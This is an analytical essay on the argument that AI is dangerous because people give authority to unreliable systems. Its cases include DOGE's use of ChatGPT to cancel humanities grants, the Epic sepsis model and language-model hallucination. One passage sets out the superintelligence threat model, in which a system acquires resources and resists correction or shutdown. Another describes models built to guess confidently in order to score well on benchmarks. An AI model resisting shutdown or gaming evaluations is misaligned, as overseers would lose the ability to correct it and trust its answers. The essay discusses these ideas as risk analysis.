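# The argument that AI is dangerous because it is too stupid, not too smart

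## What the argument claims

The incompetence argument claims that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous mainly because people give authority to systems that lack the competence for it, not because AI might become superintelligent, or far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and journalists have made versions of this argument since at least the mid-2010s. In the University of Washington's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos says the trouble with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *The Singularity*, warned of "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026)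 restates the argument in reply to an open letter by Jacob Coxon, a former safety researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, who wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The article argues that AI is "not intelligent at all" and that people have put it in charge of consequential decisions regardless.

One example comes from a lawsuit over the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 the agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the judge's ruling in the case, describes how officials chose them. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had set up that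 January, were looking for grants connected with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), which agencies had to stop funding under an executive order. Neither man had worked in government before or reviewed a humanities project, and neither read the grant applications. NEH staff had already rated the grants by hand and marked some of them "not applicable". For each grant in that group, one of the two men, Justin Fox, pasted the short spreadsheet description into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no, with a reason, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

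ChatGPT's answers were odd. It answered yes for a project to recover damaged manuscripts of ancient writings attributed to Moses, a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, and a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs. In *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, the reporter Sasha Rogelberg (2026) found in the court filings that it also answered yes for a North Carolina museum's new heating and air-conditioning system. The stated reason was that better preservation would help give access to "diverse audiences". By her count ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals, or about 91%, but it flagged only two of the eleven that concerned heating and cooling equipment. The reason it gave for the North Carolina museum would fit almost any museum's air conditioning, so someone who used that answer to predict the other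 ten would have been wrong about nine of them.

McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional. The government's lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the sorting. She replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument" (quoted in Dave Collins, Associated Press, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). She also found that there had been no "meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense, according to SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected*.

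Some of these grants might have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT printed, though. The agency's acting chairman had written to Fox that many of the projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", but that DOGE also wanted the money for deficit reduction. The wording of the question also encouraged a yes. In remarks published by the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, McMahon thought it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted grounds for cancelling. A defender of the software can therefore say that it did roughly what Fox asked. But that doesn't justify a procedure in which a one-line answer to an undefined question could decide the fate of a research project.

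### The four premises

Most published versions of the incompetence argument run its steps together. Set out separately, they are these:

1. Deployed AI systems are incompetent in ways that are hard to see.
2. People and institutions give these systems authority anyway.
3. The systems' errors then cause serious harm.
4. This harm is a greater danger than superintelligence.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell combined the first two claims in a *New York Times* article. In a passage reproduced in Arnon Grunberg's *Smart*, she wrote that people will rely on AI systems more than they should and let them act with too little supervision, "while not being fully aware of their limitations". ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, which is mostly about industry hype and influence, briefly combines the second and third claims. It says that an unreliable system with access,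 authority and too little oversight can be enough for major harm. The fourth claim is the headline of VentureBeat's *Dumb AI is a bigger risk than strong AI*.

Separating the premises matters because critics often attack different parts of the argument. Some dispute premise 1 by pointing to the rapid rise in AI capabilities, or by arguing that many apparent blunders are really competent pursuit of the wrong goal. Others respond to premise 3 that the people a machine replaces also make errors, so a list of the machine's errors proves little without a comparison to theirs.

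Premise 2 fails wherever a competent person checks the output before anyone acts on it, but it can be hard to establish whether this happened, as another DOGE project shows. ProPublica obtained the code of a tool that used older OpenAI models to label contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs as "munchable", meaning that the department could do without them. The tool processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000, and it flagged more than 2,000 for cutting. Its programmer, Sahil Lavingia, said that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and act on the results without checking them. He also said that department staff had corrected the errors and that no contract ended without human review, and the department described several rounds of checking. ProPublica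 found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. But department employees told ProPublica that they could not see who had made the final decisions, so it is still unclear how much authority the tool had.

### The systems and their failures

Both cases involve machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules and the computer applies them to data to get an output. In machine learning, as Domingos diagrams it in *Machine Learning and Intelligence*, the computer receives the data and the outputs and produces the rules. Since no one wrote those rules, engineers find out what the system does largely by testing it.

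A language model is a machine-learning system trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. According to The Wire Science, a chatbot built on one turns a prompt into probabilities, then turns those probabilities into words. Developers train the model further to give useful answers, and many current products can also search the web or run programs, but none of this guarantees that an answer is true. A fluent, confident statement from a language model that is false or has no basis is usually called a hallucination. The $34 million contracts are an example.

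Testing covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters in use. A system is brittle if it performs well on familiar cases but fails abruptly on slightly different ones. Brittleness makes distribution shift dangerous because good results on familiar cases are poor evidence of how the system will perform on new ones, and its output may look no different when the cases change.

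A system can be capable without being reliable. Capability is what it can do in favourable conditions, which researchers usually measure by average success on a test. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. For example, two programs might each process 90% of an office's forms correctly. If the first fails only on handwritten forms, the office can send those to a clerk. If the second fails with no visible pattern, and its wrong answers are worded exactly like its right ones, the office must either check every form or accept the errors. Only the first program saves the office much work, even though both have the same test score.

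Overtrust is relying on a system more than its performance justifies. It can come from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence, or from good early results. Premise 2 does not strictly require overtrust. In the NEH case, it is not obvious that anyone trusted ChatGPT's judgment; the two officials may only have wanted a reason to put in a column. An institution can give a system authority because its staff believe in it, because they have no time to check it, or because its answers suit them. Better information about the system's weaknesses would help mainly when staff believe in it.

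### Three meanings of "stupid"

Writers who call AI stupid mean at least three different things by it, and often slide from one to another within a paragraph.

One meaning of "stupid" is that the machine lacks understanding. Mind Matters (2019) illustrated this with a type of puzzle devised by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the sentence "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too thick", "it" refers to the tree, but changing "thick" to "small" makes "it" refer to the axe. People see this at once because they know about trees and axes. Such sentences were very difficult for computers, and the article concluded that it was dangerous to let such programs make decisions. Language models have since become good at these puzzles, but this meaning is still hard to test because a critic can always reply that the machine gets the answer without understanding it.

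"Stupid" can also mean that the machine fails often. Random Lengths News makes this charge too, stating that AI systems produce incorrect summaries about half the time, though it does not name the study behind the figure. Anyone with a set of test cases can check a claim about error rates, but the result can differ between systems and change within a year.

Dennett's essay accepts that machines lack understanding but denies that this makes all of them bad at their jobs. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet it is almost perfectly reliable at arithmetic. He says the same of certain medical systems, which he describes as "provably more reliable than any human diagnostician", and he thinks a doctor who overruled one would be inviting a malpractice suit. He sees danger when people credit these machines with understanding they do not have and ask them to do more than they were designed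 to do.

The remaining meaning of "stupid" is that the machine fails unpredictably. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* acknowledges that current models are impressively good at writing, coding and mathematics, but says the trouble is their consistency and their performance outside the data they learned from. The heating and cooling grants are a small example. Two yeses in eleven would be a modest error rate even if both were wrong, but nobody could have predicted which two they would be.

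Premise 1 depends mostly on this last meaning. People would soon stop using a system that failed often and openly, so frequent failure alone does not explain why they keep handing over decisions. Lack of understanding matters to the argument only if it affects performance. Many proponents think machines fail unpredictably because they do not understand what they are doing. That may be right, but the argument does not depend on this explanation.

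### The worry that premise 4 rejects

The case for fearing superintelligence is that a highly competent system could do great harm by pursuing a slightly wrong goal, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in steps. It is hard to specify exactly what one wants from a machine, as King Midas found when his wish for gold turned his food to metal. Whatever its goal, a system will probably achieve it better if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal. A system that could improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. When its makers noticed that it was not doing what they intended, they would try to correct it or switch it off. The system would then have reason to resist, and if it was far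 better than they were at planning and persuasion, it would probably succeed. The result could be human extinction, and there might be no second chance to get the design right.

Premises 1 to 3 can all be true while premise 4 is false, because premise 4 compares two harms and the first three premises cover only one of them. VentureBeat ranks "dumb AI" higher because it already exists, while nobody yet knows whether "strong AI" is possible. That makes the first harm more certain, but not necessarily greater. If careless deployment is certain to cause harm H, and a takeover has probability p and would cause harm L, then premise 4 is true only if H is larger than p × L. Nobody can work out p or L from the number of cancelled grants or misread contracts.

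Some critics dispute p directly. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the takeover story, and that advanced AI is much more likely to help humanity survive existing threats, such as asteroids or climate change, than to destroy it. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on how competent current systems are.

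Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. Its defenders claim that AI threatens human survival only in combination with human failings such as recklessness and gullibility. Since there is good reason to work on those failings anyway, they conclude that there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues accept that attention to human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they reject the conclusion because its defenders have not shown why people cannot work on both problems, and because finding out which failings matter most may require studying how a takeover could happen. One of the failings they consider is careless delegation to AI systems, which could contribute to a disaster whether the AI is incompetent or highly capable.

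## The classic statements, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines surpassed humans in general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk also made headlines that year with warnings about AI. Many of the best-known versions of the incompetence argument began as replies to these three men. Several appeared on Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman published discussions among scientists and writers.

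In *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the biggest threat from AI came from people's belief in it. He said Netflix's recommendations distracted subscribers from how few films it had available to stream. People accepted the recommendations as intelligent because they had nothing to compare them with. If enough people choose what to watch or read this way, the software ends up learning from choices it helped produce. Lanier called the likely result "mass incompetence" and contrasted it with Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also thought a swarm of killer drones would be just as dangerous under terrorists as under an AI, so people should worry about the drones. *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on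 the risks of superintelligence, likened this argument to saying that humans rule the planet because of their bodies and not their intelligence.

In January 2015 Edge asked its contributors, "What do you think about machines that think?", and nearly 200 people answered. The question mentioned Bostrom and quoted Hawking's statement that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* excerpts 32 of the essays, including one by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that people mistake a machine's performance for competence. When a program correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, for example, people assume it knows what a person who gave the same answer would know. The economist Richard Thaler, in his answer, called the trading programs behind a sudden stock-market fall in 2010 an illustration of "artificial stupidity".

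### Giving up control

Dennett's essay on "clueless machines" was another answer to the 2015 question. He thinks that many acts of delegation, each sensible on its own, could together put civilization "on auto-pilot". One example is relying on a satellite navigation system, which keeps track of the car's location better than its owner does.

Dennett saw nothing wrong with giving machines the drudgery of thought on two conditions. People must not delude themselves about what the machines understand, and they must keep their own skills. He thought the first was very hard, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot Eliza had already shown. The second is unusual among the classic statements because it gets harder to meet as machines get better. Drivers stay in practice with maps if their navigation system often fails, but if it almost never fails, they are helpless when it does. Dennett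 applied the same reasoning to the internet, claiming that if it crashed, panic could destroy society within days. He offered no evidence for so fast a collapse, but the worry about dependence doesn't rely on that claim.

This is in tension with Dennett's view that doctors ought to use a diagnostic machine that is provably better than they are. Doctors who always follow the machine will get less practice at diagnosis and be worse at noticing its mistakes or working without it. He says only that people must "somehow manage" to stop their skills from withering.

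### Not knowing where the machine works

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2015) point out in *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* that a programmer can understand each step a learning program takes and still not understand the behaviour that billions of steps produce. Their example is a program that has learned from millions of small consumer loans which applications to grant, and that chooses better than people could. If the lender then used the same method on a few thousand loans to complicated businesses, the program would quickly begin to fail, because it would have far fewer cases to learn from and each would be harder to describe. They call the range of cases where the program works its "comfort zone", which they say is hard to describe but easy to leave.

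They imagine several people asking questions about the consumer-loan program. An executive wants to know whether a program that does well in the United Kingdom will also do well in Brazil, and nobody can say. A rejected applicant asks how to do better next year, and the only advice available is to make the application look more like the successful ones. Only the executive's question matters for the incompetence argument, because it concerns distribution shift, whereas the applicant would have a complaint even if the program had never made a mistake.

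Mullainathan also made a sharper remark, that "machine stupidity creates a tail risk", meaning a small chance of a very large loss. A machine can make many good decisions and then fail spectacularly on an event that was missing from its training data. Melanie Mitchell quoted the remark in her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), and the wording here is from Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*, which reproduces her passage. The remark probably comes from the discussion of Lanier's essay, since Edge lists Mullainathan among the people who replied, and his essay with Kleinberg ends on a nearly identical phrase.

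Rare, expensive errors can be hard to detect in a trial. Suppose a lender's program earns $10 on each decision but makes a $2 million error, on average, once in 100,000 decisions. These errors cost an average of $20 per decision, so the program loses $10 per decision overall. Yet a trial of 1,000 decisions has about a 99% chance of containing no such error, and the lender would then see a steady profit.

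The example also raises a problem for one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's remedies. They want algorithms that their makers can understand, but they accept that nobody may ever be able to follow such systems step by step. In that case, they say, it may be enough to develop "a robust sense for when to trust their recommendations". A sense of trust based on experience will be least useful for events that have not happened before.

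Simison (2025) reports in *The AI Economist* that Mullainathan still thinks algorithms could dramatically improve human decisions, and that he has applied AI to economic research for more than a decade.

Mitchell's position is close to that of Kleinberg and Mullainathan. She writes that even the most accomplished systems are brittle, and that it is often hard to predict when their brittleness will show. She therefore wants people to stay involved wherever robust performance is critical, as in driving through a crowded city. She also thinks people trust AI systems too much because they attribute human qualities to them. Her *New York Times* article makes the same case and, as Grunberg reproduces it, quotes Domingos's line about stupid computers in support. She puts superintelligence "far down the list" only of near-term worries, so someone could agree with her and still think superintelligence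 is the worst danger of the century.

### Building smarter machines

Domingos himself drew a different lesson from his line. If machines were too stupid for the influence they already had, he preferred to make them smarter rather than take the influence away. Introducing an interview with him in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, Worrall (2015) noted that machine learning was already choosing which products Amazon showed its customers and helping the US National Security Agency with surveillance.

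Pedro Domingos, who wrote the most quoted sentence in this literature, wanted more machine intelligence, and soon. Different schools of machine-learning researchers each favour their own method, and in *The Master Algorithm* he hoped to combine these methods into a single algorithm. He told Inverse that this would be like the unifying theories of physics and biology, and that its effects would be "revolutionary, in all aspects of life". The book also urges readers to learn how machine-learning programs work so that they can use them well, and calls the computer "your tool, not your adversary". Jason Collins's 2017 review, *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*, said that the book's opening and close bordered on "techno-Panglossianism", or blind optimism about technology.

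His remedy works best if the only problem is that machines make too many mistakes. It less clearly addresses Kleinberg and Mullainathan's worry that algorithms were becoming harder to understand as they became more accurate. People may also give an accurate program more authority and check it less, so its remaining errors could do more damage.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also wanted smarter machines, but in *Rebooting AI* (2019) they argued that training on ever more data would not produce them. They thought a trustworthy system would need common sense, including some grasp of objects, people, time and cause. They believed researchers would have to combine learning with older methods for representing knowledge. They also blamed users for a "gullibility gap", a tendency to see human-like intelligence in machines that lack it.

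### Expecting too much

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the main problem is that people expect too much of AI. He lists some of the most famous AI systems and notes how little each could do. IBM's Deep Blue played chess better than anyone but could not move the pieces. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. A person who played Go that well would probably be clever in other ways, so people assume the same of the machine and use it for work it cannot do. Bundy points out that all software has bugs and limits, but he thinks AI differs because its narrow intelligence creates these false expectations.

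He gives designers much of the responsibility for fixing this. Their systems should detect when a task is outside their competence, warn the user, and explain their reasoning. He also wants computer scientists to tell the public about past mistakes, such as the American missile-defence plan that he campaigned against in the 1980s. Motherboard's report on the article took up this second remedy, saying that the public misunderstands AI because nobody bothers to explain it. The first remedy would be harder to carry out. If engineers cannot describe a program's comfort zone, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan claimed, it is not obvious how they could build a program that detects when it has left that zone.

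Bundy does not rule out human-level AI, but he has seen too many waves of hype to expect it soon. He also argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines' progress towards human ability cannot be measured on a single scale. This is a good objection to anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive simply because computers get faster. But a system could still exceed people on many dimensions at once, and the case for worrying about a takeover requires only that. His forecast that AI would develop as a collection of narrow tools looks wrong now that a single language model can write essays, translate and program.

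His article begins by saying that dumb machines threaten individual people but not humanity, and later makes an exception for a machine that controls weapons of mass destruction. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Hawking by a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gives that exception much more weight. It claims that computers will never match the whole human mind because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. But it accepts that AI may be an existential threat, because badly designed autonomous weapons could rapidly escalate a conflict when they face one another. This bears directly on premise 4. Most of the classic statements rank incompetence first because it is already here, but a war between autonomous weapons could also be comparable in scale to what Bostrom feared.

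The economist Gary Smith also blamed misplaced trust, in *The AI Delusion* (2018) and in the 2019 Mind Matters article *Computers’ Stupidity Makes Them Dangerous*. As an illustration, he invented 1,000 people, half of whom had suffered heart attacks, and used random numbers for their spending in 100 categories. By chance, the people without heart attacks had "spent" more on small appliances and household paper products. Smith says that a person would scoff at this result, but a computer would treat it as meaningful because it does not know what a heart attack is. If the program's workings are hidden, nobody can spot such a pattern and reject it.

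The demonstration is sound, but it doesn't establish that what the program lacks is understanding. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would make about five of the 100 categories look related to heart attacks. An analyst could test those five on a second group of people, where most of the false patterns would disappear, and a program could run the same test without knowing anything about hearts. People fall for such patterns too. In another of Smith's examples, a company tried several background colours for its website in nearly 100 countries, found that teal had done well in Britain, and changed the British page from blue to teal, but sales then fell.

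### Where they disagree

| Source | What "stupid" means | Who is mainly at fault | Remedy | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Without understanding, even when performance is excellent | People who credit machines with understanding and let their own skills lapse | Remember the limits and keep human skills, but use a provably better machine | An "urban legend" that distracts from a nearer danger |
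| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | Likely to fail outside a region nobody can map | Institutions that use machines they do not understand | Understandable algorithms, or a sense of when to trust them | Less urgent |
| Domingos | Not competent enough for the power machines already have | The machine | Better learning algorithms and users who understand them | Distant, and would need safeguards |
| Bundy | Skilled in one area and useless elsewhere | Users with false expectations, and designers who do not correct them | Systems that warn of their limits, and a better-informed public | Possible in principle, but very remote |
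| Smith | Unable to tell a real pattern from a coincidence | Businesses and governments that trust hidden algorithms | Human judgment about whether a pattern makes sense | Not the danger "today" |
| Mitchell | Brittle in ways that are hard to predict | People who give machines too much autonomy | People in the loop where errors matter | Low among near-term worries |
| Marcus and Davis | Without common sense | Developers who rely on data alone, and gullible users | Machines with common sense | Distant |
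| *Fear artificial stupidity* | Without understanding, consciousness or mathematical insight | People who would deploy autonomous weapons | Attention to autonomous weapons | Impossible |

Smith wants a person to reject a machine's conclusion when it makes no sense, while Dennett thinks a doctor who overrules a provably better machine is behaving badly. These positions conflict in practice because such a machine will sometimes be right for reasons that look absurd to the doctor. Which of them is correct in a given hospital depends on how well the machine was tested and whether the hospital's patients resemble those in the test.

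Suppose a hospital replaces its diagnostic program with one that makes half as many errors. Domingos would count this as progress. Mitchell would ask whether anyone could predict the remaining errors, and Bundy would ask whether the program warned doctors about cases outside its range. Dennett would tell the doctors to use the program if it was better than they were, but he would then have more reason to worry about them losing their skills.

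The slogan also spread to people who meant something else by it. Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All* discusses the *New York Times* reporter Quentin Hardy, who wrote that any peril from killer robots would probably come from "artificial stupidity". He seems to have meant machines too thoroughly optimised for one task. Reason compares this to Bostrom's story about superintelligence, in which a very powerful computer is ordered to make paper clips. A machine could therefore be both superintelligent and "stupid" in Hardy's sense.

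Apart from *Fear artificial stupidity*, the classic statements mostly treat superintelligence as distant or less pressing. The people who feared it did not necessarily disagree about the timing. MIRI cited a survey of leading AI scientists whose median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, and added that Bostrom expected it later than they did. MIRI still wanted research to start because it thought making such a system safe would take decades of preparation. If that is right, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's advice to worry first about incompetent machines could leave too little time to prepare for superintelligence.

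## How systems fail without warning

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked how anyone would know when a machine had left its comfort zone. Usually the machine gives no sign, and this problem is older than machine learning. In *Man and Machine*, Ahuja (2013) describes MYCIN, an early medical program that used rules based on expert knowledge. The computer scientist John McCarthy entered an imaginary male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test on pregnant women. MYCIN accepted this because nobody had thought to include the fact that men do not get pregnant. Ahuja also describes a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning system reported missile launches from Siberia at an alarm level meaning 99.9% certainty. Its radars in Greenland had picked up reflections from the moon rising over Norway, which the designers had not allowed for.

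Once someone had found a gap in a rule-based system, an engineer could add the missing rule. A machine-learning system has no written list of rules to check, so its gaps are harder to find.

### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A learning program picks up any pattern in its training data that helps it predict the right outcome. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, which hold in the training data but not in the wider world.

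Suppose a hospital trains a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The hospital uses a portable machine for patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the machine prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Patients whose images have the mark are more likely to have pneumonia, so the program learns to treat the mark as evidence of the disease. Using the mark makes the program more accurate at this hospital.

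Suppose the program is right 95% of the time where the mark is a good guide, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on images from clinics that use the portable machine for everyone. If those clinics supply 5% of the images, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 93%. If they come to supply 40%, it is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50%, or 77%. The error rate has roughly tripled, although the program hasn't changed and its answers look the same as before. The hospital will find out only if someone compares those answers with what the patients turned out to have. Even the original 93% was misleading, because the program was already useless for patients at those clinics.

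Formally, distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome, here image and diagnosis. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, as when a hospital starts to see older patients, and staff could notice that without knowing any diagnoses. At other times the same input comes to mean something different, as the mark does at the clinics. The share of marked images would also rise there, but this would worry only someone who already knew that the program relied on the mark.

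### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the hospital software company Epic Systems released a model that updated each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of those stays.

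Researchers often judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of the hospitalized patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated in time. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a patient who set off an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis. Staff would therefore have to examine eight such patients to find one case.

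Singh traced the discrepancy to how Epic had built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also used antibiotics as a predictor. An antibiotic order is a good sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, so it helps a model match the bills. But it is a shortcut, because an alert based on the order doesn't help the doctor who wrote it. When the Michigan researchers left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, and used a stricter definition of sepsis, much of the model's apparent skill disappeared.

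Distribution shift explains at most part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Some of the gap therefore comes from measuring a different outcome, and Michigan's patients need not have been unusual. Results from other hospitals are stronger evidence that the model generalized poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the same model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and got 0.65, with far more variation between sites than chance would produce. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures alone where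 its own result would fall between 0.47 and 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that did much better. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that the new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the old one at every site. Each site had first retrained it on its own past patients, which directly addresses distribution shift. But the same score still meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of alerts were false. As of August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the original model.

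### Why language models invent facts

A hospital can check a sepsis score against the patient's later diagnosis. Hallucinations are harder to check, because a language model can make up a fact about almost anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

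Kalai and his co-authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that such errors begin in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. They show that errors would arise even if every document it learned from were true. Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test, which they call Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Anyone can use a language model to take this test, by marking a statement as valid if the model assigns it more than a certain probability. They prove that

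error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − V/E − δ

where the error rate is how often the model produces a falsehood when it generates text. V is the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible falsehoods. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between how much probability the model gives to the statements it marks as valid and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better simply by scaling those probabilities up or down. So if a model misjudges 10% of the test items, it should produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

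Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday can only guess. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala worked out how often this should happen, using a method from Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the method estimates that about 20% of the next butterflies will belong to new species. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are missing from it. A pretrained model should get at least about that share wrong. It will rarely be wrong about birthdays that appear many times in the text, such as Einstein's.

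Models can also fail when the question contains everything they need to answer it. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials out of ten, answering 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as another cause of errors. For example, a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead because such questions are rare in its training text.

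### Why more training does not remove them

Training after pretraining could teach a model to reply "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's standard tests reward guessing instead. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave credit only for a correct answer, so "I don't know" scored zero, the same as a wrong answer. A student taking an exam with those rules should answer every question, and a developer who wants a high place on the leaderboards has the same reason to build a model that always answers.

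They propose telling the model a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3, or −2.6.

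| Chance of being right | Expected score, right-or-nothing grading | Expected score, target of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −2.6 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Under right-or-nothing grading, answering beats "I don't know" in every row. Under the proposed rule it does so only in the last.

The usual way of grading AI models, by counting correct answers, can favour the worse model. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* compares OpenAI's o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The o4-mini model gave more correct answers, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model declined more questions and made fewer mistakes.

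### Objections to this account

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that the earlier work by Kalai and Vempala has no real notion of truth. A "fact" there is anything that the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement absent from Wikipedia, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 paper partly avoids this by letting the analyst decide which statements are errors. But it still assumes that the training text contains no errors, and real training text contains many. Its defence is that false training text would only raise error rates, which seems right for a result about the minimum number of errors.

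*Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that hallucinations are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. A program that had a calculator and a fixed list of answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, said in a talk of the same title that further training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Some readers have nonetheless taken the paper to show that hallucination is incurable. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, says its message is that hallucinations are inherent in the statistical design of language models. Storchan's practical point is more persuasive. As models take on longer tasks, they make more separate factual claims than people can check.

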